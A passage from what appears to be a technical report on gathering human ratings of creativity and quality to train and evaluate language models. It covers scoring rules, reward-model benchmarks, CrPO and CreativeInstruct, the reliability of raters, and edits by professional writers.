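| Story C | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Rejected |

All three rules rank B first, which a single question might not have done, but they rank C differently. The sum ties C with A, because A's four points for quality and two for originality have the same total as C's one and five. If originality gets more than half the weight, C, the incoherent story, beats A, the polished one, and above about 73% it also beats B.

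The product penalises a response that is very weak on either scale. Creativity researchers already use it. For *The power of emojis*, two coders rated advertising slogans for novelty and usefulness, and the researchers multiplied the two scores for each slogan, then averaged the products for each participant. The order matters because a participant with one slogan at (7, 1) and another at (1, 7) gets 7 when the researchers multiply first, but would get 16 if they averaged first, despite having no slogan that was both novel and useful.

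But the product also depends on where the scale starts. A story rated (2.6, 3) scores 7.8, below A's 8. If the scales ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same story would score 3.2, above A's 3. A weak but highly original story rated (2, 5) scores higher than A on either scale.

A quality floor rejects both that story and C, however original they are. Its weakness is that quality stops counting once a response has passed, so a story scoring 3 for quality and 4.1 for originality beats one scoring 5 and 4. Near the threshold, a small scoring error can also decide whether a response passes. The floor still looks like the safest of the three options for creative requests. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried two ways of making a model's stories less predictable, and both produced incoherent stories often enough to fail a quality floor the researchers had set in advance.

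The team must then decide what to do with the rejected stories. It can discard C, or use it as the losing story in a pair with B. The second choice teaches the model to avoid incoherence, but B, the less original story, wins that pair. To find out which rule trains the better model, a team would have to convert the same ratings in three ways and train a model on each version.

### Reward models on creative writing

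*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a quality floor to build WritingPreferenceBench, a test of reward models. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to prompts in 51 categories, from poetry to product reviews. An automatic filter removed the roughly 15% of responses that had serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained experts then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic, 2 competent but predictable, and 3 creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of its three raters agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least 1 point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

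Standard reward models, which output a single score for each response, picked the experts' choice 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ying and colleagues contrast this with 95% on a benchmark built around safety, facts and following instructions. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but two others of the same type scored between 50% and 63%.

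The matching is looser than it sounds, because the preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. The 52.7% is an average over only four reward models, one of which was built for mathematics. Two of the four have almost identical English results, which may be a copying error, but leaving one of them out only raises the average to 53.5%. One of the four, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, well above chance on 1,200 pairs.

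Even so, the results suggest that reward models trained on general preferences give little guidance once both responses are competent. Asking a model judge which response is "more creative" instead of "better" may not help. In the small models that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested, tuning left the judges with no consistent interpretation of "more creative". A team that wants a signal about originality will probably have to collect it from people.

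### Training on human ratings of creativity

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, found such a signal in psychology, where researchers had already given people standard creativity tests and rated the answers. The team gathered these records from colleagues and a public archive into a dataset called MuCE, which holds 245,030 human responses to 587 prompts, across 25 tasks and 11 languages. At least two people rated each response for creativity, and the team screened the raters statistically before combining their ratings into one score from 10 to 50. The raters therefore judged creativity rather than which response was better, but MuCE doesn't give separate scores for originality and quality.

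The mix of tasks probably biases these ratings towards originality. Over a third of the responses propose alternate uses for everyday objects, and in that task creativity ratings correlated with novelty at 0.93.

To make training pairs, the team took English responses on which all raters agreed, dropped those scoring below 20, and paired responses to the same prompt that were at least 5 points apart. They treated the higher-rated response in each pair as preferred. This produced 42,058 pairs from 142 prompts. About 40% of them come from scientific tasks such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and fewer than 4% from stories.

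The team then changed the DPO loss so that some pairs count for more than others. The ordinary loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula and m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. Creative Preference Optimization, or CrPO, multiplies this by a weighted sum of four scores for the preferred response:

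(λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality) × −log σ(m)

Software computes all four scores, and the team rescales each to run from 0 to 1.

- Diversity is the response's average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the same prompt. By the definitions used earlier, this is a measure of novelty. With this term alone, the formula reduces to an earlier loss by Chung and colleagues.
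- Novelty is how much the spread of meanings among the response's words differs from the spread among the words of the other preferred responses.
- Surprise is the response's perplexity under another language model, so improbable text scores higher.
- Quality is the score from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B.

The human creativity ratings determine which response in a pair is preferred, and the sum only sets how strongly that pair influences training. If the preferred response in one pair scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on the first three terms and the preferred response in another scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the pairs have weights of 1.9 and 0.4, so the first counts almost five times as much.

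### What the data did and what the loss did

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned each model on 5,275 of the more highly rated human responses, then trained it on the preference pairs with either plain DPO or a version of CrPO. Comparing plain DPO with the untuned model shows roughly what the data contributed, and comparing CrPO with plain DPO shows what CrPO's loss added.

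Training on the preference data with plain DPO was enough to outperform the existing models on held-out prompts, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those models had high quality scores but low diversity, novelty and surprise. Most of the CrPO models improved significantly on plain DPO. Each version did best on the measure its loss emphasised, and the gains were usually largest with a λ of 0.5. Training a model to imitate the highly rated responses, without any pairs, gave the lowest quality of all.

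This doesn't show that the improvement came from asking about creativity. MuCE also used different tasks, and people wrote all of its responses. A cleaner test would have raters judge the same responses twice, once for which is better and once for which is more creative.

The automatic results are also partly circular, because the loss directly rewards three of the four measures used for testing. The fourth, quality, comes from a new reward model trained on the MuCE pairs, so it predicts creativity ratings and does not check independently for coherence. The team also tested the models on NoveltyBench, an outside benchmark that counts how many functionally different answers a model gives in ten attempts. The CrPO models again gave more varied answers than the existing models, which is better evidence that they repeat themselves less.

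One prompt asked the models to finish the sentence "At a sleepover we ...". GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all wrote about building a fort out of pillows or blankets, while a CrPO model wrote about building a rollercoaster out of air mattresses. But three of the ten models trained on MuCE pairs wrote about running an experiment, possibly because many of the MuCE tasks are scientific.

The human evaluation was limited to 320 comparisons between a CrPO model and a baseline, judged by fifteen people in the United States on four sentence-completion prompts. They picked the more creative response and did not rate diversity, novelty, surprise or quality separately. The model with diversity, novelty and surprise terms in its loss beat every baseline, including plain DPO. But Ismayilzada and colleagues had used automatic scores to choose each model's four best responses to each prompt, so the raters didn't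 see typical output. The comparisons were also spread across 20 pairings of five CrPO models with four baselines, or about 16 per pairing. With 16 comparisons, two equally creative models would split 12 to 4 or wider about 8% of the time by chance.

Adding the quality term raised the automatic quality scores but lowered the measure that each model was meant to improve. In the human comparisons, the model with all four terms did slightly worse than the one without quality. Ismayilzada and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between creativity and quality. The reward model that supplied the quality score may partly explain the result. Ying and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model of the same family and size did no better than chance on creative writing.

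More seriously, Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that CrPO models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt did not ask for it, though they give no rate. MuCE includes tests of malevolent creativity, in which people think up ways to take revenge, and these supplied 424 of the training pairs, about 1%. Removing them would be an easy first step, but the team doesn't report trying it. Raters told to reward only creativity have no reason to mark down a harmful idea, so a team that uses such ratings needs a separate safety score, probably with its own minimum.

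### Putting the balance into the training text

Example text can also teach a model to balance quality and creativity, without preference labels. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) had a base model and its tuned counterpart write each response together. The base model supplied words where many continuations were plausible, and the tuned model supplied punctuation and the more predictable words. Special markers enclosed each stretch of base-model text. Fine-tuning the tuned model on 12,000 of these responses taught it to insert the markers itself and to write more freely between them.

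They also tested a CrPO model on the same story prompts, which gives an outside check on it. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct stories in a set. GPT-5 mini rated coherence and relevance from 1 to 5, and a reward model based on human preferences rated writing quality from 1 to 10.

| | Vendi score | Coherence | Relevance | Writing quality |
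|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tuned model | 2.91 | 3.69 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
| CrPO | 3.85 | 3.45 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| Same mixed text, no markers | 3.98 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 5.85 |
| CreativeInstruct | 4.75 | 3.55 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

CrPO made the stories more varied but less relevant to the prompt, a loss that did not show up in its own quality measure. CreativeInstruct gave more variety with a smaller loss of relevance. The mixed text accounts for over half of its gain in variety, and the markers account for the rest and for the better writing score. Results for other models were less consistent. Qwen3 32B had no public base model, so the team trained it on text from an older Qwen pair, and the model's writing score fell from 7.39 to 6.32.

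Sahu and colleagues then asked three students with backgrounds in language technology to compare five stories from the original Llama model with five from CreativeInstruct. The students answered separate questions about diversity, quality and overall creativity. They preferred CreativeInstruct for creativity in 70.3% of cases and for diversity in 57.4%, but only the creativity result was statistically significant. On the 14 prompts that all three judged, agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for creativity and 0.42 for diversity. For quality it was −0.17, slightly worse than chance, so the team dropped that question and relied on automatic scores. Fourteen prompts are too few to conclude much about quality ratings in general, but these raters agreed far more on overall creativity, which combines diversity and quality, than on either one separately.

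## How reliable ratings of originality are

Originality ratings are worth training on only if they depend more on the responses than on the raters. The three students who compared CreativeInstruct's stories agreed fairly well about creativity, but they had only 14 prompts in common. Psychologists have much more evidence, because they were asking people to rate poems, stories and unusual uses for household objects long before language models could write them.

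### Agreement, reliability and validity

Suppose Ana scores three stories 1, 2 and 3 for originality, and Ben scores them 3, 4 and 5. Their ratings are perfectly consistent, because they rank the stories in the same order and keep them equally far apart, but their agreement is poor, because they never give a story the same score. Consistency is enough for building training pairs, provided the same people rated both responses. Selecting responses with a fixed threshold also requires agreement. With a minimum score of 3, Ben would pass every story and Ana only one.

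Reliability is the extent to which another set of similar raters would reproduce the scores. Researchers often measure it with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from the raters' habits and chance. The ICC has separate versions for agreement and consistency, and for one rater's score and a panel's average. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, cite complaints that many researchers don't distinguish between these versions. Most creativity studies report Cronbach's alpha, which equals the consistency version for a panel's average.

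The ICC also depends on how varied the responses are. Suppose differences between stories account for 55% of the variance in one rater's scores, which gives an ICC of 0.55. If the standard deviation of originality is half as large in the next batch, the variance between stories falls to a quarter, and the same rater's ICC drops to 0.23. A tuned model's candidates are often this similar, so reliability estimates from human writing are probably too high for them.

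Ratings can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what they are supposed to measure. If every rater mistook ornate prose for originality, the ratings would be highly reliable but invalid.

### The consensual assessment technique

Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, published in 1982, avoids defining creativity. It assumes that people who know a field can recognise creative work in it, even if they can't say how. As Cseh and Jeffries describe it, a study runs roughly as follows.

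1. Researchers collect works that people made for the same task or a similar one.
2. They recruit judges with experience in the field, such as poets for poems.
3. Each judge works alone, sees the works in a different random order, and rates each one against the others in the batch. The judges get no training and no definition.
4. If the task is new, the judges also rate qualities such as technical execution and aesthetic appeal, so that the researchers can check whether creativity is distinct from them.
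5. The researchers calculate how consistent the judges were. If the figure is high enough, usually at least 0.70, they use the combined ratings as the creativity score.

Judges in one earlier study were told that creativity may overlap with things like imagery and even correct grammar, and were asked to rely on "that mysterious expert sense". Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004) reprint these instructions in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*. In their own study, judges first sorted the writing into three piles (low, medium and high), then subdivided each pile to get six levels.

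Judges compare works within a batch, so a 4 in one batch may not equal a 4 in another. This does little harm to preference pairs, because both responses answer the same prompt and can be rated in the same batch. A team that wants to compare ratings across batches could partly solve the problem by including a few of the same works in each batch, as *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) describes.

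Cseh and Jeffries show how loosely researchers apply the technique, without rejecting the technique itself. Studies have used from 2 to 134 judges and scales of 3 to 10 points. In one study, each judge seems to have rated 3,564 answers. Some researchers train their judges, although the original method forbids it. It is also unclear how much experience makes someone an expert. Cseh and Jeffries also warn that a large panel can make consensus look stronger than it is.

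Validity is the harder problem. Haiying Long and colleagues analysed 84 studies that used the technique and found that their methods varied widely and did not necessarily prove its validity, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*.

### What one rater's score is worth

Published reliabilities come from panels of very different sizes, so they need converting before anyone can compare them. The Spearman-Brown formula does this. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k similar raters has reliability

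R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability, r, is 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average rating of three raters a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, and that of ten raters 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. Solving the formula for r gives the reliability of one rater from that of a panel.

Baer and colleagues had 13 experts (writers, editors, teachers and psychologists) rate work by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had 10 published poets and 106 college students rate poems by other college students. In 2009 they did the same for short stories, with 10 writers as the experts. For shorter answers, Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty (2025), in *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research*, used three psychology undergraduates' ratings of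 3,236 suggested uses for a box or a rope. Suggesting uses for an object is a test of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Works | Raters | Reliability of the panel's average | Implied reliability of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchildren's personal narratives | 13 experts | 0.957 | 0.63 |
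| Schoolchildren's stories | 13 experts | 0.940 | 0.55 |
| College students' stories | 10 writers | 0.924 | 0.55 |
| College students' stories | 106 students | 0.925 | 0.10 |
| Schoolchildren's poems | 13 experts | 0.868 | 0.34 |
| College students' poems | 10 poets | 0.832 | 0.33 |
| College students' poems | 106 students | 0.935 | 0.12 |
| Uses for a box or a rope | 3 undergraduates | 0.56 | 0.30 |

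The two expert panels come out almost the same, at about 0.55 for stories and a third for poems. The student panels look at least as reliable as the experts', but only because there were 106 students. When Kaufman and colleagues scaled the student panels down to ten raters, reliability fell to 0.533 for stories and 0.575 for poems.

Two of these figures need caution. Baer and colleagues also correlated the ratings of randomly chosen pairs of experts, and got averages of 0.76 for stories and 0.66 for poems, well above the figures in the last column. But they used only three pairs for each kind of writing, while alpha draws on all 13 raters. They think their reliabilities were unusually high because the children's work ranged so widely in creativity. The 0.56 for boxes and ropes measures consistency, and the figure for absolute agreement was 0.42. Forthmann and colleagues don't state whether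 these are for one rater or the average of three, but the width of the confidence interval fits an average.

Preference data record choices between two items, so it helps to convert these reliabilities into rates of agreement on pairs. If scores follow a bell curve, two expert raters would order a random pair of stories the same way about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rate is 61% for poems, 60% for uses of a box or a rope, and 53% for students rating stories. A team can compare these rates with the agreement on its own "which is better?" labels.

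A fair test of whether people agree less on originality than on quality would have the same people judge the same responses for both. CreativeInstruct's student judges nearly did this. They agreed far more on overall creativity than on quality, so originality may be no harder to agree on. But they were comparing sets of responses from two models that wrote quite differently, which is easier than scoring one story at a time.

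### What this does to the labelling budget

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a team would need about four experts per story or nine per poem. With raters as reliable as the students, it would need around 35 per story or 30 per poem.

Suppose a team can pay for 30,000 ratings, and one rater's reliability is 0.3. The team can rate many responses once each or fewer responses several times each, then pair the responses at random. The accuracy figures again assume a bell curve.

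| Ratings per response | Reliability | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 15,000 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 5,000 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1,500 | 86% |

For training, the first row is probably the best choice, because random errors go in both directions and partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. A rough measure of the total signal is the number of pairs times (2p − 1)², where p is the share in the right order. The three rows score about 2,000, 1,500 and 800. This calculation assumes that extra responses cost almost nothing to generate and that the errors are random. Adding more pairs will not cancel an error that all raters share, such as the halo effect.

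A test set needs more ratings per item than training data, because even a perfect reward model would score only 68% on pairs from the first row. So it makes sense to collect single ratings for most of the training data and pay for ten ratings per item on a small test set.

The cost of collecting ratings depends mostly on how long the responses are. Forthmann and colleagues assume that a rater paid $10 an hour rates 500 short answers in that time, so 30,000 ratings would cost $600. If the responses were stories and a rater managed 30 an hour, the same number of ratings would cost $10,000.

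### Estimating how informative each rater is

A simple average gives every rater the same weight, although some are much better than others at telling original work from ordinary work. Judge response theory, which Myszkowski and Storme developed in 2019, estimates this difference. It borrows from the statistics of exams, where questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. Raters similarly differ in severity and in how well they tell original work from ordinary work.

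The method assumes that each response has a true originality score, θ, which nobody observes, and works out the scores and the raters' characteristics together from the pattern of ratings. In the version that best fitted the box and rope data, the chance that a rater gives score k, on a scale from 1 to 5, is proportional to

exp((k − 1) × a × θ + d_k)

Here, a is the rater's discrimination, and the d values describe how readily that rater uses each score. The three undergraduates had discriminations of 0.72, 1.83 and 0.77. An increase of one standard deviation in originality therefore roughly doubles the odds that the first or third rater gives the next score up, and multiplies those odds by about six for the second rater.

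Under the published estimates, an average answer would get about 2.5 from the first rater and 1.2 from the second, while an answer two standard deviations above average would get about 3.4 from both. The second rater is harsher only on ordinary answers, so their scores reveal much more about which answers stand out. The model gives those scores more weight than a simple average would.

Judge response theory can also be used to remove raters. For MuCE, judge response models were fitted to each task, and a search algorithm then selected the most informative set of at least two raters in each dataset.

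### Giving each rater only part of the work

A team can save money by having each rater score only some of the responses. But if the raters score entirely separate sets, the responses given to a severe rater will look less original than they are. A planned missing-data design avoids this by making the sets overlap. With three raters and two ratings per response, raters 1 and 2 score a third of the responses, raters 1 and 3 another third, and raters 2 and 3 the rest. Because every pair of raters shares some responses, a statistical model can separate severity from originality. The team also has to account for the missing ratings when it calculates the ICC, and *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* provides code for doing so.

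Forthmann and colleagues tested designs of this kind by simulation. They generated 1,000 responses with known originality and artificial raters modelled on the three undergraduates, then measured the correlation between the estimated and true scores. Their target was 0.80, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.64. Three ratings per response fell just short on average, and four were enough. Drawing the same number of ratings per response from a larger pool of raters made no difference.

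When four raters scored every response, the correlation was 0.83 and the ratings cost $80. When each response got three ratings and a random 20% got a fourth, the correlation was 0.80 and the ratings cost about $62. For 20,000 responses, the second design would save $360 and about nine hours of work per rater. Most of the saving comes from buying fewer ratings, while the overlap keeps the remaining ratings comparable.

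These are averages over 500 simulated runs, and the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.11. A team that happens to recruit poor raters could end up well below the target. Forthmann and colleagues recommend checking reliability again once the real ratings have been collected, and redoing the simulation for other tasks and kinds of rater.

### Whether screening removes unusual taste

All of these statistics measure how closely a rater's scores agree with other raters' scores. A rater with unusual but consistent taste can therefore look the same as one who clicks at random, and screening may remove both. This is a serious problem when the data is meant to widen the range of what a model writes, because screening could bring back the preference for familiar text that the originality question was meant to avoid.

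The main reply, from Ismayilzada and colleagues, is that some raters give noisy scores because they misunderstood the task or interpreted the criteria differently. Misunderstanding the task adds only error, but a different interpretation of "creative" is harder to dismiss because it is close to a difference in taste.

The poetry ratings suggest that real differences in taste can be large. The poets' average scores correlated with the students' at only 0.22. Noise explains little of this, because both averages were reliable, and the standard correction for unreliability raises the correlation only to 0.24. For stories, the correlation was 0.71 before correction and 0.77 after. If a team pooled all 116 raters and kept those who best fitted the common pattern, the poets would probably look less informative than the students.

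Asking raters to score some responses twice would help distinguish careless raters from those with unusual taste. A careless rater will often contradict their earlier scores, while a rater with unusual taste should mostly repeat them. Repeating 50 of every 1,000 responses would add 5% to the cost. The team could then remove only the raters who contradict themselves, and decide separately how to handle the remaining disagreement.

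### Automated scorers

Software that scores originality would remove most of these costs. Forthmann and colleagues note that most of the recent programs are designed to predict human ratings, so developers need reliable human ratings to train and test them.

Unreliable ratings also limit how good a scorer can appear. A scorer that measured true originality perfectly would correlate with human ratings only at the square root of their reliability. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.3, the maximum correlation is 0.55 against one rater, 0.75 against the average of three and 0.90 against the average of ten. A correlation of 0.7 is therefore close to the maximum if three people rated each response, but well below it if ten did.

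Much of the work on automated scoring has used English answers to the alternate-uses task, although newer scorers cover more languages and tasks. Rating uses for a rope well is weak evidence that a scorer can judge a short story. The standard general reward models that Ying and colleagues tested transferred badly, averaging little better than chance on creative writing. One model that reasoned before judging did much better, so software can do the task.

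A highly original response is likely to be unlike anything in the scorer's training data, so the scorer may be least accurate on the responses that matter most for variety. Training can make this worse, because a language model that learns from the scores will move towards whatever the scorer overrates and may end up producing kinds of text that no human rated.

A team should therefore test a scorer on kinds of task that were not in its training data. Ismayilzada and colleagues held out two whole tasks, poems and sentence completion, to test their language models this way. The team should also check the scorer separately on the most unusual responses, with fresh ratings from several people, because a scorer can correlate well with human ratings over a whole batch by separating dull answers from average ones. Until a scorer passes both tests, using it to choose which responses people rate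 is safer than letting it replace the raters.

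## Using professional writers and other experts as raters

A professional writer's choice between two stories is more reliable than a student's, but recording only the choice leaves out most of what the writer noticed. Writers can also cross out a stale sentence, name what is wrong with it, write a better one, explain why they prefer one story, or rank several versions. Researchers have used all of these as training or test data.

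Professional writers might also reduce typicality bias, since they learn to avoid clichés. Their edits improve individual texts, but there is much less evidence on whether a model that learns from these edits gives more varied answers.

### What writers change in a model's prose

Much of the evidence on edits comes from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), which first appeared in 2024. In the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote paragraphs of fiction, travel writing and other non-fiction, under instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language. These models are now old, so the study's list of faults is best read as a description of earlier models.

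Eight writers first edited 25 paragraphs each and described every problem in their own words. The researchers merged the writers' 50 labels into seven faults: cliché, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. Eighteen writers then edited 1,057 paragraphs of about 200 words. They highlighted each problem passage, labeled it with one of the seven faults, and rewrote or deleted it. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of them, sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The mix was similar for all three models.

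To check that the edits were improvements, twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, one edited by another writer, and one edited by the model. Three writers judged each set, and nobody judged a paragraph they had seen before. The writer-edited version came first 65% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and the original came last 60% of the time.

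The model's own edits had an average rank of 1.99, about halfway between the other two, whether a writer or the model had marked the passages to rewrite. Having a writer mark passages without rewriting them therefore did not improve the ranking, so a team with a small budget should spend it on complete edits.

### From an edit to a reward

Two stories that a model wrote independently can differ in plot, tone and length, so a rater's choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered, whereas an edited paragraph differs from its original only where the writer changed it. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) describes a Writing Quality Reward Model trained on a set of 1,282 edited paragraphs.

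1. A language model writes the paragraph. A writer edits it, then scores both versions from 1 to 10.
2. Some writers score much more harshly than others. One gave unedited text a median of 7 and another gave it a 2. The researchers therefore rescale each writer's scores to a common average and spread, after which the rainstorm paragraph has 3.3 before editing and 7.0 after.
3. The edited version counts as the preferred one. The pair enters the training data twice, once in each order, so that the reward model can't learn to favour whichever paragraph comes second.
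4. Each version also enters on its own with its score. One edited paragraph therefore gives four training examples, and the 1,000 paragraphs set aside for training give 4,000.
5. Training penalises the reward model when it picks the unedited paragraph, and also for the squared distance between its score and the writer's. Scoring the original rainstorm paragraph at 5 would cost (5 − 3.3)² = 2.89.
6. The finished reward model reads a new paragraph and gives it a score from 1 to 10.

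That score could replace r(x, y) in the training objective. Chakrabarty and colleagues used it more cautiously, to choose among candidates a model had already written.

The method assumes that every edit is an improvement, but other writers ranked the edited version first only 65% of the time. It also works best when edits are small. Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) built *Beemo*, a dataset of 2,187 edited responses for testing software that detects machine-written text. They recommended changing 20 to 40% of each response, but the editors changed about 70% on average, and some reported that rewriting whole sections worked better than repairing them. With that much changed, the original and edited versions are not a much more controlled comparison than two separate responses. A lead editor checked every edit for Beemo, which would be a sensible precaution for preference data too.

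### How closely the reward model matches writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the reward model on five sets of text pairs. The table shows how often it picked the preferred text, with GPT-4o for comparison. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Texts compared | How the preferred text was decided | Writing Quality Reward Model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paragraphs and model imitations | Researchers assumed the original was better | 99.8% | 7.5% |
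| *New Yorker* stories and model stories | Three experts ranked them | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| Model paragraphs, some edited by writers or models | Three writers ranked them | 72.6% | 37.8% |
| Well-known authors and students imitating them | Researchers assumed the author was better | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| Chatbot responses to creative requests | Members of the public chose | 51.0% | 55.4% |

The average of 74.3% is misleadingly high. No expert compared the texts in the first row, and a commercial detector of AI text scored 100% on them, so recognising machine prose is enough to do well there. The *New Yorker* result comes from only 72 distinct pairs. The third row is the fairest test because writers ranked those paragraphs themselves. GPT-4o scored 37.8% on that row, well below chance, so it tended to choose the version that writers liked less.

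The researchers then tested the reward model on new text. They collected 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on the writers' edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below its draft, then grouped each draft with its highest-scoring revision and a random one from the rest. Nine professional writers ranked the texts within these groups, with three writers per group, for a total of 300 rankings.

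The top-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Choosing the top-scoring revision instead of a random one improved the average rank by 0.51, three times the 0.17 improvement of a random revision over the draft. The reward model and the writers agreed on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when the model's scores for the two texts differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer had only a 55% chance of preferring the higher-scoring text, so small differences in reward barely predict which text a writer will prefer.

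Agreement of 66% may be close to the limit. By the estimate in the previous section, two experts would put a random pair of stories in the same order about 69% of the time. The comparison is rough because the earlier experts rated whole stories by students rather than three versions of one paragraph.

### Written reasons

A reward model trained only on which story won can learn any feature that happens to correlate with winning. Two groups have tried to prevent this by making the reward model write out reasons before it chooses.

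In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba trained a reward model using more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters. The screenwriters had not recorded reasons for their choices, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate them. Gemini judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers kept its reasoning only when it chose the screenwriters' preferred story both times. They first trained the reward model on the roughly 1,400 pairs that passed this check. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs on which several language models agreed.

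The largest version chose the same story as screenwriters 68.3% of the time on 500 further pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 62.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%. A conventional reward model of the same size as the largest version, which outputs only a score, reached 54.1%. With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Li and colleagues then used the reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter story writer, and had people compare its stories with other models' on 300 new prompts. The raters preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and Gemini's in 25.4%, with the rest tied. Some of this lead must come from the model's other training, which included a large body of stories and about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. The full system also won 62.7% of comparisons against a version trained the same way but with the conventional reward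 model.

This supports rewards that include reasoning, but doesn't show that screenwriters' labels were better than anyone else's, because no version was trained on lay readers' labels. The method also weakens the influence of the screenwriters' taste. It includes reasons only where Gemini agreed with the screenwriters, and the extra pairs contain only choices that several models agreed on, which are unlikely to favour unusual stories. It is unclear how much of the training data came from people, because the main text describes a mixture of human and machine labels, while an appendix attributes the preference data to machine annotation.

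Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used reasons that people had written. They took these from HelpSteer3, a successor to the HelpSteer datasets with expert annotations, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. The reward model lists its own points in order of importance and then chooses a response. Another language model matches the two lists, using each point at most once. The reward for a judgment is

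reward = average precision of the reasons × (1 if the choice is right, otherwise 0)

Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the reward model's list. Suppose an expert gave four reasons and the model matches two of them, in first and third place. Its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the same two reasons came fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. If the model makes the wrong choice, it scores zero regardless of its reasons.

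Language models tuned with the resulting reward model scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of a standard benchmark, compared with 62.0% when training had rewarded only correct choices. Wang and colleagues suggest the gain came from requirements in the prompts, such as word limits and elements the text had to include. If so, the tuned models were following instructions more closely, which is useful but has little to do with originality.

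A separate test on creative writing showed a similar pattern. Before training, the model recovered 24% of the reasons people gave. Rewarding only correct choices lowered this to 17%, while rewarding reasons as well brought it to 25%. The reasons in the training data came from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, so they may have taught the model little about fiction. A team that wants reasons about staleness or surprise would have to collect them for stories.

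Collecting preferences also requires deciding what to do when people disagree. For the creative-writing test, three people annotated each of 350 samples, and the researchers removed every sample on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. This gives the test clearer answers, but the 41% they removed probably includes many texts that some readers loved and others didn't.

### Experts and lay readers

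If experts and ordinary readers had the same preferences, the main reason to pay experts would be to reduce noise in the ratings. Measuring the difference directly would require both groups to judge the same AI texts. The test sets in the table above allow only an indirect comparison, because the public and the experts judged different texts.

The contrast still suggests that the public's labels are not merely noisier versions of the writers' labels. On the model-written paragraphs, the reward model trained on writers' edits picked the writers' choice 72.6% of the time, but it did no better than guessing on the public's pairs. GPT-4o picked the writers' choice on those paragraphs only 37.8% of the time, but it picked the public's choice 55.4% of the time, which is clearly above chance with 1,959 pairs. If the public's labels differed only in noise, GPT-4o should have fallen below 50% on the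 public's pairs as well.

Other differences could also explain this pattern. The public's pairs include responses of up to 2,000 words, while the reward model had trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400. The requests also varied more, and a user may have picked a response because it followed the request better. So the gap of about 22 percentage points between the reward model's two results does not measure how far expert and public taste diverge.

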